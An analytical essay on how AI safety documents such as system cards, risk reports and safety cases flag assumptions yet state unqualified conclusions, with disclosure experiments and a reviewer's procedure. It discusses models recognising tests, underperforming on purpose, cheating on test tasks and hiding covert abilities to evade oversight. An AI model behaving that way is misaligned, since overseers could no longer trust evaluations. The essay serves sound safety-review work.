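# Acknowledged but Unaddressed Assumptions in AI Risk and Safety Arguments

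## What it means to flag an assumption and leave it open

Companies that build advanced AI models, and outside groups that test them, publish documents that argue for conclusions about danger, such as that a model is safe enough to release or that a dangerous ability will arrive within two years. Any such conclusion rests on assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for it to follow. Quite often the writers name one of these conditions, concede that it may not hold, and then word the conclusion as if they had never mentioned it.

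An assumption is flagged when the authors say that their conclusion depends on it or state a doubt about it. It is left open if they neither support it with evidence nor allow in their conclusion for the possibility that it is false. An open assumption matters more if it is load-bearing, meaning that its failure would change the conclusion or a decision based on it. Some open assumptions are not load-bearing. Calling an assumption open describes only how the argument handles it, so the assumption may still be true and the conclusion could still be right.

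### The documents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It informs the decision whether to deploy that system in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars have since adopted them. Some AI developers now include safety cases in their safety policies, and researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have drafted templates for them. Feakins and colleagues also describe a known failure, "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the argument.

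Developers publish model cards and system cards to describe a model, its tests and its known limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. The company publishes a card with each release to explain why it decided to deploy the model, and customers can use the card to decide whether to rely on it.

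A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose collectively. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing such risks, in-house experts draft a report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and decide whether its assessment is adequate and how it should affect deployment and further development.

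Forecasts estimate what AI will be able to do, or what harm it will cause, by some date. Research groups, evaluators and individual forecasters write them, and companies and governments use them to judge how soon safeguards must be ready. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, included a forecast in its late-2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It projected the capabilities of OpenAI's models six months ahead and asked whether development up to that point would be low-risk.

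### Hiding, supporting, narrowing

A hidden assumption is an unstated condition that the conclusion depends on. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) probably contains one. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI-automated research and development as "very low" on the ground that Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to automate such work fully. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and objected that AI might speed up AI research substantially before it automates all of it, which could also add to the risk. The argument therefore needs the premise that acceleration short of full automation does not matter much. A reviewer has to infer an unstated premise like this from the gap between the evidence and the conclusion, but at least knows what to check when the premise is flagged.

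Some documents fall between the two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed a framework in which the developer acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not specify them. The assessment gave the framework 50% on that criterion. A blanket caveat, such as "our methods are imperfect", is vaguer still because it isn't tied to any particular claim. It flags no assumption, since no finding could ever confirm or remove it.

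Such vagueness is common. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Eighteen discussed limitations but only 12 discussed assumptions, none thoroughly enough for the top mark. The discussion was mostly general and not tied to particular choices of method. The scores measured only how fully each report disclosed its limitations and assumptions, so even a report with the top mark might have left its assumptions unaddressed.

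Supporting an assumption means producing evidence that it holds, or that little changes if it fails. METR's main measure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimated this at 2 hours 42 minutes, assuming that the model failed tasks because they were too hard for it. Some test tasks turn out to be broken, so METR read through many failed runs of an earlier version of the model, identified seven problematic tasks and recalculated without them. The horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes, well inside the original margin of error (75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), and METR judged that its risk assessment still held.

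Testimony can also serve as evidence, though it is weaker. While reviewing a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR expected the conclusions to depend on. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist for GPT-5 made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Such answers are evidence even though they come from the company under review, but outsiders cannot assess them when METR is unable to publish them, as happened with Anthropic's.

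Narrowing leaves the assumption unproved and changes the conclusion, or the decision based on it, to fit. Anthropic did this several times in its September 2026 system card. It raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. One version of the model scored within a range of concern on a test of running influence campaigns, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared saturated (so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models). The company also found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons, so it treated the model as able to and applied the matching protections.

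One document can leave an assumption open in one place and allow for it in another. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that the August 2026 edition of the company's report "essentially concedes versions of my objections" at several points without altering its conclusions. A central claim of that edition is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to work against human oversight without leaving traces. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic flags this assumption, worrying that it may be wrong and noting that many of its other claims would then fail too. Yet Anthropic did allow for the added uncertainty by rating the risk "low" rather than the "very low" that its claims implied at face value, a step Mowshowitz endorsed. A reviewer therefore has to assess each assumption separately, because a verdict on the whole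 document would miss these differences.

### "If A, then C" and "C"

The sentence "if our tests drew out everything the model can do, then it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" is a conditional conclusion, of the form "if A, then C". The unconditional conclusion is C, that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. The conditional can be true even when the testers didn't push the model hard enough and it can in fact carry out such an attack. To get from the conditional to C, one also needs A as a premise, with its own support.

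The difference also shows in numbers. Suppose the authors are 95% confident of C if A holds, and 80% confident of A. If they know nothing about what happens when A fails, their confidence in C could lie anywhere from 76% (C always fails with A) to 96% (C holds regardless):

P(C) = 0.95 × 0.80 + P(C if A fails) × 0.20

Anyone who carries the 95% over to C unchanged is in effect setting the unknown term to 95% too, which assumes that C is just as likely when A fails as when A holds. If that were so, there would have been no reason to flag A.

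Authors seldom drop the condition all at once. In Anthropic's February report, the body of the section on automated research gives several pieces of evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 0.613 on one set of automated tests. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, so these tests no longer ruled it out. In a survey of 16 technical staff, none thought the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tooling. METR later criticized the survey's sample size and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Finally, Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady over the past year, "but we have low confidence in this".

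The overall assessment, a page later, is that the risk is very low "due to the capability limitations noted above". The entry in the table at the front of the report reads only "Very low". Each step relies on the result of the previous one but omits its qualifications, which can happen without any single sentence being false. The format didn't force this omission, since the same table's entry for novel chemical and biological weapons reads "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

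METR agreed with this section's "very low" rating because of evidence that came in after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

METR's own practice is better, though incomplete. The summary of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation concludes that further development would pose low risk "if trends hold", and the later statement of the conclusion keeps this condition by referring to "on-trend" AI agents. But the assessment also rests on key assumptions, listed in a table, for which METR relied on assurances from OpenAI. One is that the model's training gave it no incentive to hide relevant information. METR took these assurances as true without verifying them. The summary mentions this reliance, but doesn't include it in the "if", so anyone who quotes only that sentence leaves out the assumptions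 that depend on OpenAI's word.

Arguments that AI is dangerous can lose their assumptions in the same way. "If computing power keeps growing at its present rate, AI will replace human researchers by 2028" can become a headline that gives the date and omits the condition.

### Fair reasons for leaving an assumption open

Sometimes an assumption stays open because no responsible developer could run the experiment that would settle it. Anthropic explained in its February report that it could not easily infer from strong scores on biology tests how much a model would help a real attacker, in part because it has to test models on stand-in tasks rather than the dangerous tasks themselves.

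Assumptions also stay open because time or money runs out. METR wanted to know whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would do better with different scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works through long tasks. It could not run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks as its main test, so it had to settle for a rough comparison.

An author may also leave an assumption open because it makes little difference to the result. Models sometimes cheat on test tasks, and METR scores those attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, which METR said would not change its conclusions. An author who has done this calculation can reasonably move on, but one who only has a feeling that the difference is small has weaker grounds for doing so and should say that it is only a feeling.

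Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published exploratory documents that they call "sketches" of safety cases. A sketch is useful largely because it shows which assumptions a finished argument would have to support.

These reasons excuse an author for not giving evidence for an assumption, but they are a much weaker excuse for stating the conclusion as if it didn't depend on that assumption. An author who cannot test assumption A can still write "if A, then C" instead of "C", which adds only one clause.

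### A fictional risk report

Suppose a developer publishes a risk report on a new model and concludes that the yearly chance of it causing a serious incident is below 1 in 1,000. The developer flags four assumptions in the body of the report but gives only the figure in the summary. Both the report and the figure are invented for the calculations and scoring in later sections.

- A1: the tests drew out the model's full ability. Testers call this effort elicitation, and if it falls short, the model can do more than its scores suggest. METR faced the same question with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

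- A2: the model behaves in use as it did in tests. This could fail through evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, which may change how it behaves. A model might also underperform on purpose. METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had significantly misled its testers in this way, and added that its evidence was weak.

- A3: the test tasks resemble real ones. The error can run in either direction. METR has generally found that AI agents do worse in messy real settings than on software benchmarks; some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. With the stand-in tasks for biological weapons, Anthropic could not tell how far the scores would carry over.

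- A4: users will not gain much better tools within the year. This one concerns the future, so no test of the present model can settle it. The nearest real parallel is METR's six-month projection, which put the time horizon of OpenAI's models at no more than about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, provided that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend.

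## What disclosing a weakness does to readers and authors

Authors who flag an assumption without addressing it may be counting on readers to trust the conclusion less than its wording suggests they should. Experiments in medicine, psychology and economics bear on whether readers do this. Some also measured how disclosure changes the behavior of the person who discloses, and those results are more worrying.

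### Readers who see the limitation

Medical abstracts are the nearest parallel to a risk report that flags a doubt and keeps its conclusion. For *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) took abstracts from 30 systematic reviews, articles that gather and assess the existing studies of a treatment, all of which favoured the treatment. The team made two versions of each abstract, one that left out limitations and one that described them in a sentence or two just before the conclusion. In a review of drugs for advanced urinary-tract cancer, readers of the longer version learned that the studies were small, that none was blinded or placebo-controlled and that two had closed early. Both versions concluded that the treatment significantly improved patients' chances of a response.

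The team randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all of whom had published clinical trials, to read one abstract each and rate their confidence in the results from 0 to 10. Confidence averaged 4.4 among those who saw the limitations and 4.6 among those who did not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 0.7, so the added sentences may have lowered confidence by up to 0.7 of a point or had no effect. Ratings of the conclusion's validity and of the treatment's benefit to patients differed even less.

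The clinicians may not have ignored the limitations. About half had written a systematic review themselves, and confidence was below the midpoint of the scale in both groups. Yavchitz and colleagues suggest that such experts already expect weak studies and publication bias, so the extra sentences may have given them no reason to change their ratings. They also note that the limitations were neutrally worded and that the conclusion was unchanged. The trial cannot separate these explanations. Other disclosures do affect readers. In earlier work that the team cites, learning that industry had sponsored a study lowered readers' opinion of its methods and their willingness to believe its findings.

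A conclusion stated as a number may be especially hard to discount, because people's estimates move towards whatever figure they have just seen, an effect known as anchoring. Cain's dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students could win prizes for accurate answers to questions such as the size of the US population. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, or an artificially low one. Others read only that the source might be pushing them one way or the other, and another group read that the number was random. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

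Expertise offers limited protection against anchoring. Cain also cites a study in which professional estate agents' appraisals of a house shifted with its listing price, which they were supposed to disregard. If safety reviewers respond similarly, a reviewer who reads "below 1 in 1,000" in the fictional risk report and then learns that A1 may be false will probably adjust too little from that figure. Reading the assumptions before the headline figure is an easy precaution.

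### Objections mentioned and objections answered

Research on persuasion distinguishes only mentioning an objection from also answering it. In a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared both approaches with one-sided messages, which leave objections out. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the results. Messages that refuted the objection were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages across 42 studies (a correlation of 0.08), while messages that only mentioned it were slightly less persuasive across 65 studies (−0.05). Either choice accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how far people were persuaded (the square of the correlation).

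In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) later reanalysed all 107 studies together, with 20,111 participants. The average effect of including the other side was −0.002. The prediction interval, the range in which a similar new study's effect would probably fall, was −0.277 to 0.273. The average is therefore almost no help in predicting whether raising an objection will help or hurt a particular document.

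An open assumption resembles an objection that the author mentions but does not answer. On these figures, authors have little to fear from flagging one, because readers on average lower their opinion of the message only slightly. Whether a slight reduction is right depends on the objection. If the testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, the safety conclusion might no longer hold, whereas a doubt about two broken test tasks might not justify any reduction. The studies measured persuasion, not whether participants reached the correct view.

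The persuasive advantage of refuting an objection doesn't show that the refutation is sound. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that many studies have found that people who think harder about a message become more sensitive to the quality of its arguments. A reviewer with a week to spend on a risk report should therefore judge its arguments better than someone skimming an advertisement would, but most of the report's readers will have less time.

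### Ranges, words and trust

Some authors don't disclose uncertainty because they expect readers to stop trusting them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, participants read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third saw the estimate with a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

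When the four online experiments were pooled, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The verbal statement also lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21, while the range hardly changed it. On the BBC site, readers who saw that unemployment was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as before. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a survey experiment with 10,519 people on COVID-19 statistics. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

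So an author who can put a range on a figure loses little by printing it. But readers may not be able to judge how wide the range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others, with no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. They suspect that participants had no context for judging whether a range was wide. METR's wide margin of error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon could give an untrained reader the same impression as one a quarter as wide. In the fourth experiment, on the contested topic of migration, participants also rated their trust in the conclusions based on the number. No way of stating the uncertainty made them significantly less trusting than people who saw the number alone.

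Readers also disagree about what giving a range says about an author, and averages hide this disagreement. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as the opposite.

These experiments all concerned uncertainty about a measured quantity. A flagged assumption usually raises doubt about whether the measurement supports the conclusion at all. van der Bles and colleagues call doubts about the quality of the underlying evidence "indirect uncertainty" and leave readers' reactions to it for future research. The finding that ranges do little harm to trust therefore may not apply to a sentence such as "we may not have drawn out everything the model can do".

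### Caveats that drop out on the way

The experiments above showed readers the caveat, but published abstracts often omit it. Yavchitz and colleagues selected only reviews whose full text reported the risk of bias in the underlying studies, yet just 9 of the 30 original abstracts mentioned any limitation. The other 21 left out the risk of bias reported in the full text, although many clinicians rely on the abstract and sometimes can't get anything else.

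News reports also usually drop the uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues note that the press normally prints the unemployment rate as a single figure. The BBC sometimes adds the word "estimated", but in the online experiments neither "estimated" nor "around" made readers see the number as more uncertain than the figure alone. An editor who shortens a paragraph of doubts to one hedging word has in practice deleted the doubts, even though the sentence is still accurate.

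Readers can also miss uncertainty that a summary reports. In *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings*, 813 midwifery students read summaries of two systematic reviews and picked the statement that best described each main finding. About 60% chose correctly when the finding was clear, and about 40% when it was uncertain. The two reviews differed in other ways, so the uncertainty may not explain the whole gap, but most students still misread the uncertain finding right after reading about it.

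A condition is more likely to reach later readers if the author writes it into the conclusion, as in "if our tests drew out its full ability, the model cannot …", than if it appears only in a limitations section. People who copy the conclusion then copy the condition too, unless they cut it. An author can also lose the qualifications within one document, before any journalist or summarizing software handles it, as happened with the "Very low" in the front table of Anthropic's February risk report.

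### Authors who have given fair warning

In the best-known experiment on how disclosure affects the people who disclose, it made advisers less careful, although authors might become more careful because they know that readers are on guard. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the experiment, which concerned conflicts of interest, where an adviser gains from giving slanted advice. The details below come from Cain's dissertation, which shares that title.

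The experimenters divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Estimators earned more the closer they came to the value of a jar of coins, but they saw the jar for only about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine it closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when it was high. Only one of those two groups told estimators about this conflict, in large bold type directly under the suggestion.

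The six jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Advisers also recorded private estimates, which they were paid to make accurate, and comparing these with their suggestions shows how much of the difference was deliberate. The suggestions were within a dollar of the private estimates when advisers had no conflict, $3.32 above them when the conflict was undisclosed, and more than $7 above them when it was disclosed.

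*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two explanations. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice inflates it to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which doing the right thing makes people feel freer to act less admirably afterwards. An adviser who has given fair warning may therefore feel less guilty about misleading someone. Moral licensing can also carry over between settings. *Moral Licensing* (Hong, Tirole and Zhang) reports that moral behaviour in public prompts more selfish behaviour in private.

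In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) repeated the result with a different task. Each of 97 advisers saw a large grid of dots and learned that 409 were filled in. A partner who had seen only a small corner of the grid had to estimate the number of filled dots. Partners earned $5 for an answer within 10 dots of the truth, while advisers earned most if the answer was at least 100 too high. Advisers overstated the number by 29 on average when their conflict of interest was secret, and by 92 when they knew their partner would learn of it.

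The warned partners reported less trust in the advice, but they overshot by 100 on average, compared with 14 for the unwarned partners. As a group, then, the warned partners had not discounted the advice at all. Lower reported trust is therefore poor evidence that a disclosure has protected anyone.

The result reversed in a second experiment, in which advisers could turn down the conflicted pay scheme and choose one that rewarded accuracy. With disclosure, 33% accepted the conflict, compared with 63% without it. Disclosure also reduced the average overestimate in the advice from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who declined the conflict gave an ethical reason. Among those who accepted it, disclosure no longer made the advice significantly more biased. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it harder to feel licensed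 to give biased advice when they have chosen the conflict themselves.

Researchers still disagree about how often disclosure backfires outside the laboratory. Feedback, penalties and professional norms might offset the effect, and Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, use another coin-jar experiment to argue that competition for clients may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are wary of experiments in which disclosure had good outcomes, because they think it works best when the laboratory setup makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers would find it much harder to spot a safety team that has convinced itself that its optimism is justified.

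An AI developer that reports on its own model profits from the release, so it has a conflict of interest it cannot decline, like the advisers in the first dot experiment. But many of the assumptions it flags are more like the conflict in the second experiment, because the developer can do something about them. It can run more elicitation before publishing, which would leave it less to disclose about A1. It has no such remedy for A4, which concerns future tools. If the analogy holds, a duty to flag assumptions should help most where the developer can still remove the weakness, and the danger of licence is greatest where it cannot. The analogy is loose, because the coin and dot experiments tested only the disclosure of a conflict of interest, which is different from disclosing a weak point in an argument.

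### The case for disclosure

Silence is still no better, because disclosure tells outsiders where to look, even if most readers never do. METR could not have criticized the wording of the staff survey in Anthropic's February report without knowing about the survey. Disclosure can help in this way even if the average reader doesn't adjust correctly for the weakness, as long as one competent person has access to the evidence and a way to get an objection taken seriously.

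Disclosure can also be a sign of honesty when it puts the author at risk. A developer that writes "our result fails if the model recognised the test" has told critics exactly what to attack and can later be proved wrong. A blanket caveat carries no such risk. Cain quotes a notice from the stockbroker Charles Schwab that the firm, its employees, directors or consultants "may have" positions in the companies it discusses. Honest and dishonest firms could both print that sentence, so readers learn nothing from it, though it may still protect the firm legally. The risk of a specific disclosure depends partly on its audience. If reviewers deduct points for every admitted doubt, authors will soon admit fewer doubts.

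Disclosing a weakness can earn too much trust. Cain cites evidence that managers who announce bad news about future earnings gain credibility, at least in the short term. A candid paragraph about one assumption could likewise make readers trust the rest of a report more. In the trial of medical abstracts, readers who saw limitations rated the reviews as slightly more rigorous (4.4 against 4.1), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

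Economists argue that readers can also learn from silence. Sah and Loewenstein attribute to the economists Grossman and Milgrom the argument that if people can credibly reveal bad information about themselves and do not, others will assume the worst. In an invented example, five developers know that the yearly chance of a serious incident with their models is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 10,000 respectively. Customers cannot tell them apart and assume the average, 3, for any developer that says nothing. The developers at 1 and 2 therefore gain by proving their figures. The three still silent average 4, so the developer at 3 gains by disclosing too. The last two average 4.5, so the developer at 4 also discloses, and customers can infer that the one still silent is at 5.

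This reasoning fails if any of several conditions is not met. Developers must be able to prove what they disclose, and outsiders often cannot check a statement about how a company trained its model. If proof would expose trade secrets or help attackers, a developer with a good figure may also keep quiet, so silence no longer implies a bad one. Customers must also believe that the developer knows its own figure. A company that never tested whether its model recognises evaluations has nothing to reveal, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that tested and hid the result, which gives developers a reason not to run the test.

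Finally, readers must notice when a disclosure is missing. In a third experiment, with 248 advisers, Sah and Loewenstein let some choose whether to disclose and told them that their partner would be informed if they declined. Only 23% of these advisers accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% under compulsory disclosure and 39% with no disclosure. Readers of ordinary publications get no such notice. Cain cites a survey in which scientific authors disclosed fewer than 1% of their conflicts, which would make little sense if readers took every missing statement as an admission of a conflict.

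A missing assumption is easy to overlook in a 200-page system card. A checklist such as METR's makes the omission visible because an unanswered question is left blank. A reviewer can easily get the same effect by listing the assumptions the argument should need before reading which ones the authors flagged.

### From coin jars to system cards

None of these experiments had AI safety reviewers read an AI safety document. The clinicians in the trial of medical abstracts are the closest match, since they were specialists reading technical claims in their own field. But each read only one abstract, in an online survey, without the full article. A safety reviewer can spend days on a document, question its authors and compare it with the previous edition, so a specific caveat ought to help them more than it helped the clinicians. The weak effect of warnings on anchored guesses is harder to dismiss,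 because the estate agents were specialists too.

The findings on advisers need even more caution when applied to company reports. Students handing anonymous notes to strangers risked no reputation, whereas a company that publishes a report every few months has critics who remember the last one. On the other hand, several people write a company's report, others approve it, and the document doesn't record what each of them privately believed. Researchers could detect exaggeration in the coin-jar experiment because the advisers had written down their own estimates, but a reviewer of a risk report rarely has anything comparable. An internal forecast made before the company agreed on the headline figure would come close and is worth requesting.

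Researchers could easily design a direct test by giving three groups of safety reviewers different versions of the fictional risk report. One version would flag no assumptions, one would flag A1 to A4 and keep "below 1 in 1,000", and one would flag them and make the figure conditional. Each reviewer would then estimate the chance of a serious incident and decide whether to approve the release. If the first two groups gave the same answers and the third gave different ones, the wording of the conclusion would have affected reviewers' judgment when the flags alone had not. The experimenters would also need versions with harmless assumptions, because a reviewer who marks down every report that admits a doubt is no better calibrated than one who marks down none.

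## Finding the flagged assumptions in a document

In a long system card, a doubt about a rating may appear in a footnote or an appendix a hundred pages from the rating. A reviewer can use six steps to find such doubts and match them with the conclusions they affect.

### The procedure

The first step is to copy every conclusion from the summary word for word, with its rating or number. To keep the reviewer from anchoring on the ratings and numbers, a colleague could do the copying and hide them until the reviewer has read the rest of the document.

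The reviewer then reads the whole document for caveats, including the limitations section, footnotes, captions and appendices, and copies each caveat word for word with its page number, because a paraphrase can easily make a doubt sound stronger or weaker than the authors intended. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) offer a template for these records. They drew on 46 papers, most of them about documenting defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim in a safety case might fail. The card has fields for what the doubt is, who raised it and when, which part of the system it affects, why it matters and how the developers responded. They tried it on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

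The third step, matching each caveat to the claim it could undermine, takes the most judgment. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the model's behavior in tests "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", an earlier model, but added that both models showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, which they did not always voice. If both recognized tests about equally often, the comparison may still hold, and the caveat mainly calls into question claims about how Mythos 5 will behave in use. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported better results than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also that the new model voiced evaluation awareness significantly more than its predecessors. This caveat could undermine the comparison as well, because a model that behaves better when it notices a test could score higher without being better aligned.

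Some caveats won't be tied to any particular claim. The reviewer lists these blanket caveats separately, after checking that the authors don't make them specific later, perhaps in an appendix.

The fifth step is to compare the wording of each conclusion in the summary with the wording in the body, and note every condition, range or admission of low confidence that the summary omits. In Anthropic's February risk report, this comparison would have shown that the "low confidence" stated in the body is missing from the front table.

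The last step is to compare the document with its previous edition. If a caveat has been removed, the authors should have new evidence to justify the removal, and if a conclusion has become firmer while its caveats stayed the same, they should explain why. A single edition can also change after publication, so a reviewer should keep a dated copy. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and added a list of revisions two days later. Most were small corrections, but one concerned the description of its safeguards for the development of frontier language models.

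For the fictional risk report, the second and third steps might produce this table (the quoted wording is also invented):

| Assumption | Where it appears | Wording | Claim it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the tests drew out the model's full ability | Footnote to the test results | "Further elicitation might raise these scores." | The model cannot do the dangerous tasks in the tests |
| A2: the model behaves in use as it did in tests | Appendix | "We cannot exclude that the model recognized some tests." | The model will not cause harm on its own initiative |
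| A3: the test tasks resemble real ones | Limitations section | "We built the tasks from public training exercises." | The model cannot do the real versions of these tasks |
| A4: users will not gain much better tools within the year | Definition of "yearly risk" | "The estimate covers the model with the tools available at release." | The figure holds for the whole year |

Since the summary gives only "below 1 in 1,000", the fifth step would mark all four assumptions as missing from it.

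### Mapping an argument

Diagramming an argument makes it easier to match a caveat to the claim it affects. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into parts that are useful for this. The claim is what the author wants readers to accept, and the grounds are the facts offered to support it. The warrant is the general rule by which those facts support the claim. A qualifier, such as "probably", limits how strongly the claim holds, and a rebuttal is a condition under which it would fail. Authors often leave the warrant unstated, so it is a good place to look for hidden assumptions.

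The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, contains a short argument about alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model itself acts in harmful ways nobody intended. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 "as posing very low alignment risk", and Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the card's conclusion, which again puts the risk at "very low", though higher than in a comparison case. In Toulmin's terms:

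- Claim: Opus 5 poses very low alignment risk.
- Grounds: Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, tests found no new concerning properties in it, and Anthropic rated Fable 5's risk as very low.
- Warrant (unstated): a model that is no more capable and no worse aligned than a very-low-risk model also poses very low risk.
- Qualifiers: "overall", which allows that Opus 5 may beat Fable 5 at particular skills, and "observed", a word Anthropic puts before the model's covert capabilities and which allows for others that testers did not see. Both words limit the grounds and leave the claim as it was.
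- Rebuttals: Anthropic rated Fable 5's risk too low, Opus 5 is better at some skill that helps a model evade oversight, or the tests missed a concerning property.

The reviewer writes the rebuttals and then searches the card for each one. If Anthropic raises the point anywhere in the card, the reviewer classifies the matching assumption as flagged, and otherwise as hidden.

The map also shows that the rating of Opus 5 depends on the rating of an earlier model. After Anthropic raised its rating of this risk to "low" in August, anyone relying on the July card had reason to ask whether one of its grounds still held.

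Toulmin's parts work well for a single step. For whole documents, safety engineers more often draw trees in the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation (CAE) or the similar Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In a CAE diagram, the top-level claim rests on sub-claims and an argument for why they are enough, and every branch should end in evidence. The Opus 5 tree would have three sub-claims, and the branch about Fable 5 would end in a different document. A branch with no evidence is easy to see in such a tree. In GSN, a hollow diamond under a claim marks it as "undeveloped", as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs as Judges*.

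### A map of the GPT-5 system card

Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to OpenAI's 60-page system card for GPT-5 in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, a paper for the 2026 MoDRE workshop on requirements engineering. Two annotators, one versed in AI safety and the other in machine learning, collected every statement about what the model can or cannot do, or about a threat OpenAI had reduced. They agreed on the list with a third expert in meetings that took about ten hours over three weeks. They worked backwards from each claim to the requirement it seemed meant to satisfy. For each ambiguous term, they recorded whether OpenAI had defined it or they had interpreted it themselves.

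They found 74 claims and 22 implied requirements, and support for the requirements was very uneven. Twenty-nine claims concerned chemical and biological capabilities. Only one claim, a set of scores on the BBQ bias benchmark, supported the requirement that GPT-5 be fair, and OpenAI never defined fairness. The card contained no direct evidence for a requirement about users' emotional dependence on the model, because OpenAI had only described research it planned to do.

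Khuu and colleagues then drew the chemical and biological argument as a "justification diagram", a simplified version of Toulmin's model with conclusions, strategies and evidence. The diagram separated the two dangers, which OpenAI discusses together. The chemical side relied on a single threshold assessment and on safeguards, while the biological side had three further strategies. Half of the evidence in the diagram was about safeguards, so a reviewer would know to look hardest for caveats about them.

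The method is better at exposing missing evidence than at finding flagged doubts. The annotators collected claims but not caveats, and a justification diagram has no place for a qualifier or a rebuttal. A reviewer who borrows the method should add both. The method is also slow. The ten hours of meetings were in addition to the reading, and the card was less than a third as long as Anthropic's September card.

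### What software can find

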